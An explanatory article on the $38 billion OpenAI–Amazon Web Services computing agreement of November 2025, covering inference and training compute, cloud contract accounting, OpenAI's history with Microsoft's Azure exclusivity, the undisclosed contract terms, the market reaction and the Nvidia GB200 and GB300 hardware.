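# The $38 billion computing agreement between OpenAI and Amazon

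## Renting computing power for AI

On November 3, 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing over seven years from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS was to supply it on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to OpenAI (2025). On February 27, 2026, the two companies expanded the agreement by $100 billion, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Some accounts therefore date the original deal to February 2026, but OpenAI (2026) described the $38 billion contract as already existing when it announced the expansion.

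OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the AI models behind it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and software to companies and governments over the internet. Microsoft, a longtime backer of OpenAI, runs a rival cloud called Azure. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until early 2025, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). Nvidia designs the leading graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Most developers use these chips to train and run AI models.

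### Training and inference

An AI developer needs computing power to train models and to run them. During training, chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

Developing an AI model costs much more than the final training run that produces it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data (training material generated by AI models). This spending depends mainly on how many ideas a developer wants to try and at what scale, and it does not rise when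 ChatGPT gains users.

Inference is different because every request takes up chip time. The research group Epoch AI describes the steps in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The chips first process the whole request at once and store the intermediate results in memory. They then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they must fetch the model's weights from memory again. For Kimi K2.6, the openly available model in Epoch's example, that means moving about 500 gigabytes each time.

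An operator makes this affordable by answering many users together, since one reading of the weights serves all of them. The saving has a limit. With requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch's simplified calculation puts it at about 870 simultaneous users for a rack of 72 GPUs. Past that point the chips are already calculating as fast as they can, and further users mean either slower answers or more racks. (The calculation is optimistic about speed. After checking it against 111 benchmark runs, Epoch cut its estimate of one rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second.)

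The computing needed for inference grows with both the number of users and the length of their requests. Requests of 25,000 tokens lower the limit from 870 users to about 130. Epoch estimated that all the chips of Nvidia's two newest types sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second on the short requests, but only 500 million on requests of 128,000 tokens. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, generate long requests, so a developer could need many more chips even if its number of users stopped growing.

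OpenAI's audience was still growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, while serving around one billion people. Research had received a larger share the year before. The AWS machines were for both purposes, and OpenAI stressed that it could shift them between the two as its needs changed.

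### What a cloud company supplies

AI chips need a building designed around them. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators pass liquid through metal plates on the chips, transfer the heat to water and expel it outdoors through large chillers. The site also needs electricity from the grid or its own power plant, backup generators, a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job, and staff to run it all. The cloud company provides all of this and charges customers to use the machines.

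A developer with enough money and time could build its own data center. Epoch AI put the cost of Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas intended for OpenAI, at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years, with a few thousand workers on site. Across the large sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from breaking ground to a gigawatt of capacity ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Renting from a company that already has machines in place is much quicker. OpenAI could start using AWS's computers on the day of the announcement.

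Renting also suits a company that is short of cash. The Associated Press noted that OpenAI was not making a profit when it signed. A rental contract let it pay over years for equipment someone else had to buy up front. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

One drawback of renting is the price, because the customer pays for the cloud provider's profit as well as its costs. AWS earned about $46 billion in operating income on about $129 billion of sales in 2025. The customer also depends on the provider's construction schedule.

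Cloud companies became known for letting customers pay only for what they used and stop when they liked. A customer who signs for seven years gives up much of that freedom. The main reason to do so is scarcity, since a developer that expects a shortage has good reason to reserve machines early, even at the risk of reserving too many. In a letter to shareholders in spring 2026, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that AWS still could not meet all customer demand. Two large customers had asked to buy the entire 2026 supply of one type of AWS processor, and AWS had turned them down. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold, although it called its demand figures highly uncertain.

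### How a compute commitment works

A compute commitment is a promise to buy a stated amount of computing over a stated period. The amount can be a minimum. For example, Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) described OpenAI as promising to spend at least $38 billion. The headline sum is the total for all the years, and the customer does not pay it at signing.

In a hypothetical contract, a developer promises to buy $10 billion of computing over five years. The cloud company first spends $6 billion on a building and chips, then $200 million a year on electricity, repairs and staff. It brings the machines into service gradually, so the first year's bill is the smallest. The developer pays each bill on time.

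| | Service delivered (revenue) | Backlog at year's end | Supplier's total cash gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $0 | $10 billion | −$6.0 billion |
| Year 1 | $1 billion | $9 billion | −$5.2 billion |
| Year 2 | $2 billion | $7 billion | −$3.4 billion |
| Year 3 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$1.6 billion |
| Year 4 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| Year 5 | $2.5 billion | $0 | +$3.0 billion |

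On the day of signing, the supplier has no revenue from the contract. It has a backlog of $10 billion, the value of services it has sold but not yet delivered. As it delivers the services each year, it moves part of that sum from backlog to revenue. If construction runs a year late, the backlog stays at $10 billion for another year, and the dates in every later row of the table move back a year.

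Real suppliers attach the same condition. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, counts contracts in its backlog "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements." Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the first quarter, lists about $364 billion in commitments not yet recognized as revenue, mostly for AWS, with an average of 5.5 years left to run. Amazon said the timing of the revenue would depend on how much customers used and on its own performance.

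Amazon had received very little of the money in its backlog. It records advance payments from customers separately as unearned revenue, which came to about $25 billion at the end of March 2026, including subscriptions to its Prime shopping service. A backlog therefore represents services that the supplier has yet to deliver and that customers, for the most part, have yet to pay for.

### Capital expenditure

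The $6 billion at the top of the table is capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. This spending comes first because AWS cannot bill for a machine that is not running. Amazon said in the shareholder letter that it pays for land, power, buildings, chips and network equipment six to 24 months before it bills customers for them, depending on the item. Data centers then last 30 years or more, but chips and servers last five or six, so a seven-year contract can outlast the first chips installed to serve it.

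Accounting rules spread the cost of long-lived assets such as data centers over their useful lives (depreciation), so a company can report high profits while spending more cash than it brings in. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9%, the highest in its history. Yet D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company's free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus its spending on property and equipment, was negative $42.4 billion over the preceding twelve months. Amazon expected capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Most of it was for AI data centers, but the total also includes robots and satellites.

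In the letter, Jassy defended this as normal for a fast-growing cloud business. He argued that cash flow weakens while spending rises faster than revenue, then recovers a couple of years after the new capacity enters service. He also argued that signed contracts made the spending predictable, citing OpenAI's commitment of more than $100 billion.

The argument is sound about the timing, but it assumes that the customers will pay. If the developer in the invented contract failed after year two, the supplier would still be $3.4 billion short. It would own a building with decades of use left and chips with perhaps three or four years. The chips are the larger expense. Epoch AI estimated that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of the $44 billion it takes to build a gigawatt of server capacity. Another tenant might take over the chips, but the price would depend on whether computing was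 still scarce.

### Dollars, chips and gigawatts

Companies choose which units to use when describing the size of these deals. OpenAI and AWS gave the November agreement in dollars and chips but didn't state its power capacity, while for the February expansion they gave dollars and gigawatts and left out the number of chips.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to power around a million American homes. The unit describes how much electricity a site can draw at any moment. It became common because power is hard to obtain and limits how many chips a site can run, whoever makes them. Outsiders can also estimate a data center's power capacity, as Epoch AI does from satellite images of cooling equipment.

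Converting between the units is unreliable, partly because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's capacity slightly more than tripled in gigawatts, from 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, it grew more than fourfold, from about 386,000 to about 1.7 million by Epoch AI's central estimate. A plain count of chips has the same weakness, since a newer chip can do far more than an older one.

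A gigawatt can refer to a site's total power or only to what its computers can draw. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, and is typically about 1.3 times the computers' power. Epoch AI's construction cost of $44 billion is per gigawatt of computer power. Per gigawatt of total site power, the cost is closer to $30 billion.

Dollar figures are the hardest to compare because building a data center is a one-time cost, whereas a rental contract pays for years of use. Using a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Rent also includes the supplier's profit and reflects any discount for the size or length of the contract.

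## OpenAI and Microsoft's cloud, 2019 to October 2025

OpenAI used Amazon's cloud before it used Microsoft's. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with AWS among its donors. By the following summer it was running its research on AWS, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire found these details in court files from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. (Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The files are a partial record, since they are exhibits selected to support his case.)

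In August 2016 Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that Microsoft had offered $50 million of computing over three years. Altman complained about Amazon's contract terms, especially its marketing demands, and thought its technology was not that good. That November, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud.

OpenAI could still use other cloud providers. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs, to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided the project would cost too much, and OpenAI took it to Google. By early 2018 some people at Microsoft doubted that the relationship was worth expanding. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs." But he also worried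 that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure.

### How Azure became exclusive

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said its research required a lot of capital for computing. It thought that building a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. According to Microsoft (2019), OpenAI would also move its existing services to Azure, and the two companies would build new supercomputing technology together.

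In a June 2019 memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment, Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by using its own infrastructure to train AI. GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial that Scott wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands were large enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, but Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure sales than from the investment itself.

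The companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train the language model GPT-3. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. With the last investment, Microsoft (2023) stated that Azure would run "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services." OpenAI (2023) described the exclusivity in nearly the same terms. OpenAI's API (application programming interface) lets businesses send requests from their own software to OpenAI's models and receive the answers.

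Under exclusivity, OpenAI had to rent its computers from Microsoft and run its API on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft relaxed the rental requirement in 2025 but kept the API requirement until 2026.

Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, sold access to them through Azure, and received a share of OpenAI's revenue. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified in May 2026 that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue through March 2025. The Information, a technology news outlet, put the total at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, counting server rentals and sales of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Wetter put Microsoft's OpenAI-related spending, including investment commitments, infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion as of June 2026. Subtracting the spending from the revenue would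 not give Microsoft's profit or loss, because the figures cover different periods and the infrastructure will keep producing revenue.

OpenAI gained machines that it could not have afforded to build, but in return it depended on one supplier's capacity. In early 2023 Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had reached its limit of six million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

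### The right of first refusal

OpenAI got its first large addition of computing capacity from outside Microsoft while Azure was still its exclusive cloud platform. On June 11, 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it would provide the capacity by extending Microsoft's Azure platform onto Oracle's own cloud, which let OpenAI use Oracle's machines without leaving Azure. After the announcement, OpenAI clarified that it was still training its most advanced models in Microsoft's cloud, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

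Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on OpenAI's new computing capacity on January 21, 2025, as OpenAI and its partners launched the data center project Stargate. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025), which required OpenAI to offer it any contract for more computing first and to use Azure if Microsoft could supply the capacity. Otherwise, OpenAI could sign with another company, as Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership* explained. Microsoft did not announce how long it had to respond or whether it had to match a competitor's price.

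Microsoft also approved in advance OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models." The rest of the partnership was to continue through 2030. OpenAI's API still ran only on Azure, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology in its products, and the companies still shared revenue. Microsoft said OpenAI had also made a "new, large Azure commitment" but gave no figure.

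Microsoft had less use for its right of first refusal in 2025 because it was cutting back. The Decoder reported that it continued to develop land but stopped or delayed some construction and orders for cooling and electrical equipment. OpenAI shifted much of its training to Oracle and the data center developer Crusoe, which were building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas, the first Stargate campus.

On March 10, 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract to supply OpenAI with up to $11.9 billion of computing to train models and serve users. OpenAI would also receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock. *Microsoft chose not to exercise $12 billion Coreweave option* (Semafor, 2025) reports that Microsoft had declined an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional CoreWeave capacity before OpenAI took the contract. This option was separate from Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's business,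 but the episode shows that Microsoft was willing to let OpenAI rent from another company even when Microsoft could have bought the capacity itself.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI also agreed to use Google's cloud to run its services, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business. Google's models compete with OpenAI's, so by then OpenAI was willing to rent from even a direct rival. AWS was the only large American cloud company not yet supplying OpenAI.

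### Early contacts with Amazon

OpenAI and Amazon had been in contact for at least two years by then. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which it filed with US regulators when it agreed to invest in OpenAI, includes a letter signed by both companies that refers to a mutual nondisclosure agreement between Amazon and OpenAI's operating company, effective May 23, 2023. Companies sign such agreements to exchange confidential information, so the two had something confidential to discuss in 2023, but the date does not establish the subject or whether the talks continued without a break.

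GeekWire inferred from the agreement that the companies had been talking for years, and suggested that Microsoft's right of first refusal had probably delayed a deal. In May 2023, before that right existed, OpenAI faced a greater obstacle because it had promised all its computing to Azure. Amazon turned to another developer that September, when it made its first investment of $4 billion in Anthropic.

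On August 5, 2025, AWS began offering two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Customers could use them through AWS's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, and through SageMaker, its set of tools for building and running AI systems. Amazon said this was the first time OpenAI's models had been available to AWS customers. Two weeks later, AWS stopped requiring Bedrock users to request access to the models, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025).

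These were open-weight models, meaning OpenAI had published their weights for others to download and run. AWS could host them on its own machines without connecting customers to OpenAI's API, so the API remained exclusive to Azure. OpenAI's most advanced models were still unavailable on AWS. The arrangement also didn't give OpenAI any computing power, because AWS was distributing OpenAI's models rather than renting machines to it.

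### The agreement of October 28, 2025

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it approval rights over such changes. A financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

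Fortune (2025) reported that the talks with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on September 11 and completed the deal on October 28. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion.

Several clauses depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The table is based on the summary OpenAI (2025) published on the day of the agreement.

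| Subject | Terms from October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|
| New computing contracts | Microsoft loses its right of first refusal |
| Azure purchases | OpenAI commits to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services |
| OpenAI's API | It stays exclusive to Azure until AGI |
| Products developed with other companies | OpenAI may develop some jointly; API products must run on Azure, but non-API products may run on any cloud |
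| US national security customers | OpenAI may give them API access on any cloud |
| Open-weight models | OpenAI may release models that meet certain capability criteria |
| Declaring AGI | An independent panel of experts must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | They run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, but not OpenAI's consumer hardware |
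| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | They last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Revenue sharing | It continues until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others; limits on computing apply if it uses OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI |

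The $250 billion was on top of OpenAI's existing Azure commitments and more than six times the size of the later AWS contract. OpenAI's summary did not include a schedule for spending it. In exchange for this order, Microsoft gave up its first claim on all of OpenAI's new computing contracts, some of which it might not have wanted.

### What the new terms allowed

OpenAI signed with AWS on November 3, six days after its October 28 agreement with Microsoft. The change that mattered most in that agreement was the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal. Since January, OpenAI could in principle have signed with AWS, as it could with CoreWeave and Google, but it would have had to offer the business to Microsoft first. Microsoft could then have kept $38 billion from its largest cloud competitor by supplying the machines itself. Six days is a short time to negotiate a seven-year contract, so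 OpenAI and AWS had probably begun talks while the old terms still applied.

The clause on non-API products may have helped too. OpenAI wanted the AWS machines for inference as well as training, and people use ChatGPT directly rather than through the API. If the clause covered all of OpenAI's products, it allowed AWS to serve ChatGPT's users. However, it appears in the paragraph on products that OpenAI develops with other companies, so it may have covered only those.

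OpenAI was only renting computers under the November agreement, so it did not need the freedom to develop products jointly. That freedom became important in February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon announced that they were building a product together. They then had to determine whether it was an API product, which would have to run on Azure, or a non-API product, which could run on AWS.

OpenAI's October summary did not define either term. A service that takes a single request from a customer's software and returns an answer is clearly an API. An AI agent is harder to classify because, although a business might also reach it through software, it can remember earlier work and act in several computer systems. OpenAI and Amazon could call the whole agent a non-API product, while Microsoft could reply that the agent still relied on API requests to OpenAI's models. In a joint statement with OpenAI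 in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described its exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, which treat each request separately. That word does not appear in the October summary, and the boundary remained in dispute until the companies amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

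## The agreement of November 3, 2025

OpenAI and AWS announced their agreement in a short joint statement but did not publish the contract, which sets out what each company owes the other. The statement is a summary for customers and investors, and some of its wording is much firmer than the rest.

### The sum and the seven years

The $38 billion is the agreement's firmest term. OpenAI called it a "commitment," but did not use that word for the delivery date or any later expansion. Axios interpreted the sum as a minimum. The companies never wrote "at least," but they wrote that the agreement would have "continued growth over the next seven years," which suggests they expected OpenAI to spend more.

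OpenAI and Amazon have not said whether OpenAI must pay for machines that it leaves idle. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic's contract requires it to pay Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with payments due as Amazon delivers. OpenAI's contract may well have a similar clause, since AWS has to buy the machines whether or not OpenAI uses them.

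The agreement's seven-year length is also inexact. ETCentric's *OpenAI Sets $38 Billion AWS Deal for Training and Inference* (2025) gives it as "at least seven years." Seven years from the announcement would end in November 2032. But AWS was to install the machines in stages, and if each batch came with its own seven-year term, the last term would run to late 2033.

The phrase "continued growth" is hard to reconcile with the delivery schedule. If AWS installed everything by the end of 2026, OpenAI's annual bill would rise during that first year and then level off. (Spread evenly over seven years, $38 billion is about $5.4 billion a year.) Growth after 2026 would require more machines, so the phrase probably refers in part to purchases that OpenAI had not yet promised to make.

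### The delivery dates

OpenAI was already using some of the capacity on the day of the announcement. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI signs $38 billion Amazon Web Services deal for Nvidia-powered cloud compute* that Dave Brown, Amazon's vice president of compute and machine learning services, confirmed this to CNBC. Brown called it "completely separate capacity," which Jacobs took to mean separate from what AWS had promised other customers. The first machines were in existing AWS data centers, and Amazon planned to build more for OpenAI later. Brown did not say how many chips were ready, so the initial capacity could have been small.

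The companies "targeted" the end of 2026 for deploying all the capacity, which is weaker than a guarantee. Amazon's chief executive, Jassy, was just as careful, writing on X that "We expect to have all of the capacity deployed" by then, as quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI inks $38 billion deal with Amazon for compute*. Some press coverage was less cautious. *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, described all the planned capacity as "set to come online" by the end of 2026.

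The contract may set firm dates and penalties for missing them, but the companies have not disclosed any. They also did not define "deployed." It could mean that AWS has installed a machine, that AWS has switched it on, or that OpenAI has accepted it as working, and only the last of these gives OpenAI any computing. Because the companies gave no exact figure for "all capacity," outsiders cannot tell how many chips AWS had to install to meet the target.

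The wording on later years is even vaguer, giving OpenAI "the ability to expand further into 2027 and beyond." This could describe an option, meaning AWS would have to supply more machines if OpenAI asked for them. Such a right would be valuable to OpenAI during a shortage and expensive for AWS, which would need to hold land and power in reserve. It could also mean only that the companies were open to another deal, which they could have negotiated anyway. They announced no quantity, price or deadline for an expansion. When they expanded the agreement in February 2026, they announced a new sum, which fits the second reading better but does not rule out an earlier option.

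### The chips

AWS agreed to provide "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs of two recent types, the GB200 and the GB300. Read literally, that means at least 200,000 and fewer than a million. The companies did not disclose the mix of the two types or whether AWS would replace the chips with newer ones during the seven years. Bloomberg's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* (2025) says OpenAI is paying for access to the GPUs, so AWS presumably keeps them when the agreement ends.

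The phrase "clusters topping 500K chips" in the joint statement describes AWS's experience in running large systems, not the size of OpenAI's order. It may refer to Project Rainier, for which Amazon planned 500,000 of its own Trainium chips. The companies did not mention Trainium in the statement, and Brown declined to say whether OpenAI would use it.

OpenAI could also expand to "tens of millions of CPUs." A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The companies mentioned the CPUs in connection with AI agents, which need both CPUs and GPUs. When an agent writes and tests a program, for example, GPUs run the model that writes the code, and a CPU can run the program.

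Axios described the CPUs as an option, so OpenAI apparently did not have to buy tens of millions of them, and perhaps did not have to buy any. The companies also left unclear whether the $38 billion would cover them or OpenAI would pay extra. It is also uncertain whether "CPUs" meant physical processors or virtual CPUs, the unit in which AWS usually sells this kind of computing. Each virtual CPU is only a small part of a physical chip, so tens of millions of them would be a far smaller purchase than tens of millions of processors.

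### What the companies did not disclose

Besides the contract itself, OpenAI and AWS withheld:

- the price of each chip or hour of computing, and whether it falls as the chips age
- the minimum that OpenAI must spend in each year
- the locations of the data centers
- the conditions under which either side can leave early, and what it would then owe
- any compensation for late delivery or for machines that fail

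The yearly minimums and the exit terms matter most for judging how secure the $38 billion is. For the same announced total, a customer that owes most of the money in the last two years and can leave before then for a modest fee has promised much less than one that owes equal amounts every year and cannot leave.

OpenAI and AWS did not say in their announcement which country the data centers are in. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI would use Amazon's data centers "in the U.S.," and Jacobs also placed the GPUs in American data centers. That location is plausible, and the reporters may have learned it directly from the companies.

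Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, reports a backlog of about $244 billion at the end of December, with an average of 4.1 years remaining. The note that gives this figure does not mention OpenAI. Jassy had put the backlog at $200 billion at the end of September, so it grew by about $44 billion in the quarter of the OpenAI announcement. That increase is large enough to include a $38 billion contract, but it does not show how much of OpenAI's contract Amazon had counted, because AWS also signed other customers in those months and delivered services that reduced the total.

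In the same note, Amazon told investors that its work under customer contracts, and the revenue from it, can continue past the original end date. Amazon was describing its contracts in general, but if this applies to the OpenAI contract, a delay in delivery might push some of the $38 billion past the seven-year term without canceling it.

Amazon listed OpenAI with Visa and the National Basketball Association among its new AWS agreements when it reported its results for the end of 2025. The most likely source for OpenAI's side of the contract is the prospectus it would publish before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon became public through its prospectus. OpenAI filed for an IPO in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By December OpenAI had moved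 the share sale to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), so the public may have to wait until then for the terms.

### Why OpenAI wanted the deal

Altman explained the agreement in the announcement by saying that "scaling frontier AI requires massive, reliable compute." RTÉ reported that he had described OpenAI as committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing, and that he eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week. No single cloud company could have supplied that much. OpenAI was buying ahead of its income. The week before the announcement, Altman had called this "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing.

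The second reason was to depend less on one cloud. Altman came closest to saying this when he said that the partnership "strengthens the broad compute ecosystem," but he did not mention Microsoft. Semafor's *OpenAI secures $38B Amazon cloud deal* (2025) is more direct, presenting the contract as a move away from "sole dependence" on Microsoft. This overstates the change, because OpenAI was already renting from CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. The AWS contract was also far smaller than OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, and about an eighth the size of its reported $300 billion contract with Oracle. Even so, another large supplier would help OpenAI in later negotiations, although Altman did not give this as a reason.

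### Why Amazon wanted the deal

Amazon's executives presented the contract as proof of AWS's quality. Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said its infrastructure would "serve as a backbone" for OpenAI's ambitions and pointed to the "immediate availability" of its machines. In a LinkedIn post quoted in CRN's *AWS CEO On $38B OpenAI Deal, ChatGPT, Nvidia GPUs*, he called the deal "a powerful reminder of why organizations trust AWS." Jassy stressed AWS's "unusual experience running large-scale AI infrastructure" in a post on X, reproduced in LatestLY's *Amazon Web Services Announces Multi-Year Partnership With OpenAI*.

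AWS had reason to want such a reminder because some investors feared that it had fallen behind Microsoft and Google in AI, although it was still the largest cloud company. In the third quarter of 2025, its sales grew 20% from a year earlier to $33 billion, while Azure grew 40% and Google Cloud 34%, by Jacobs' figures. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AWS, since a smaller business can grow by a higher percentage without adding more sales. Still, Amazon had no large contract with OpenAI, the best-known AI company, before this agreement, while its rivals already had them.

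An average year of the OpenAI contract would add about 4% to AWS's sales, which CRN put at an annual rate of $132 billion. The contract was probably more valuable to AWS as an endorsement. Amazon already supplied Anthropic, but it had also invested $8 billion in that company, so skeptics could question how freely Anthropic had chosen AWS. Amazon owned no stake in OpenAI in November 2025. Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm PP Foresight, told RTÉ that the deal was "clearly a strong endorsement" of AWS's ability to supply computing on this scale.

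### Amazon's shares

Amazon's shares closed at a record $254 that Monday, up 4%, according to ETCentric. Other accounts give a larger rise because they were written while the market was open. Sherwood News reported a gain of 5% in early trading, and RTÉ gave the same figure later in the day. Linn (2025), in *Amazon stock sees 4.8% single-day gain after $38B deal with OpenAI*, reported 4.83%, at a price of $256.01. Linn's figures imply a Friday close of about $244.20, which is consistent with a 4.0% rise to $254. Any account that gives a rise of 6%, to about $259, must also describe a price during the day.

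Estimates of Amazon's gain in market value also depend on whether they use the share price during trading or at the close. RTÉ reported that the company was on course to add nearly $140 billion. With about 10.7 billion shares outstanding, the closing price implies a gain closer to $105 billion.

Even the smaller figure is almost three times the whole contract's value. At AWS's 2025 operating margin of about 36%, the contract would produce less than $14 billion of operating profit over seven years. Investors must therefore have been responding to more than this one sale. They may have expected further orders from OpenAI or thought better of AWS's position in AI.

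A general rise in the market does not explain much of the gain. Shares of more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 fell that day, and an index of the "Magnificent Seven," a group of large technology companies that includes Amazon, rose only 1.2%, according to Bloomberg's *‘Mag Seven’ Surge as Amazon’s Deal Fuels AI Wagers* (2025). Microsoft's shares dipped briefly on the news. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, raised his target for Amazon's share price from $330 to $340.

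Investors may also have reacted to part of the news before Monday. On Amazon's earnings call the previous week, Jassy had said the $200 billion backlog left out several unannounced deals from October, which together exceeded all the business AWS had signed in the third quarter. Sherwood News took this as a hint about OpenAI. If that is right, the companies had agreed on the contract by the end of October and waited until November 3 to announce it. Amazon's shares rose nearly 10% on the Friday after the call. AWS's strong results may explain most of that rise, but the hint of large new contracts could have contributed. If it did, Monday's 4% gain understates the market's response to the deal.

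## The Nvidia machines and what $38 billion buys

OpenAI and AWS announced a total price and a rough number of chips, which is enough to estimate what OpenAI pays per chip. That figure covers more than the chip itself, because OpenAI is renting the GPUs in racks of 72 that work as one computer, along with the processors, memory and network that supply them with data.

### From the chip to the rack

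The basic unit is Nvidia's GB200 Superchip, a module with two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace CPU. The GPUs do nearly all of a model's arithmetic, while the CPU prepares data and sends them work. Nvidia lists 372 gigabytes of fast memory for the two GPUs, or 186 gigabytes each, and a combined reading speed of 16 terabytes a second. At that speed, each GPU can read its entire memory about 43 times a second. Inference depends heavily on this speed because the GPUs must reread the model's weights for every token.

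A rack holds 36 modules, two in each of 18 trays, according to *Hardware*, Nvidia's guide to its own version of the machine. Nine more trays contain switches for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Copper cables at the back of the rack connect the modules to the switches, so any GPU can send data to any other. Each GPU has an NVLink speed of 1.8 terabytes a second. That figure counts both directions, as the hardware news site Wccftech notes, so a GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second while receiving the same amount.

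The GB300 keeps this layout but uses a newer GPU, the Blackwell Ultra, which has about 50% more memory. It is also 1.5 times as fast at calculations on four-bit numbers. These take up little space and are quick to process but are less precise, so developers use them mainly for inference. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports no speed gain for eight-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are more common in training. A training job would therefore benefit mostly from the extra memory and a faster network connection.

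| Per rack | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Grace CPUs | 36 | 36 |
| GPU memory | 13.4 terabytes | about 20 terabytes |
| Speed with four-bit numbers | 720 petaflops | 1,080 petaflops |
| Speed with eight-bit numbers | 360 petaflops | 360 petaflops |
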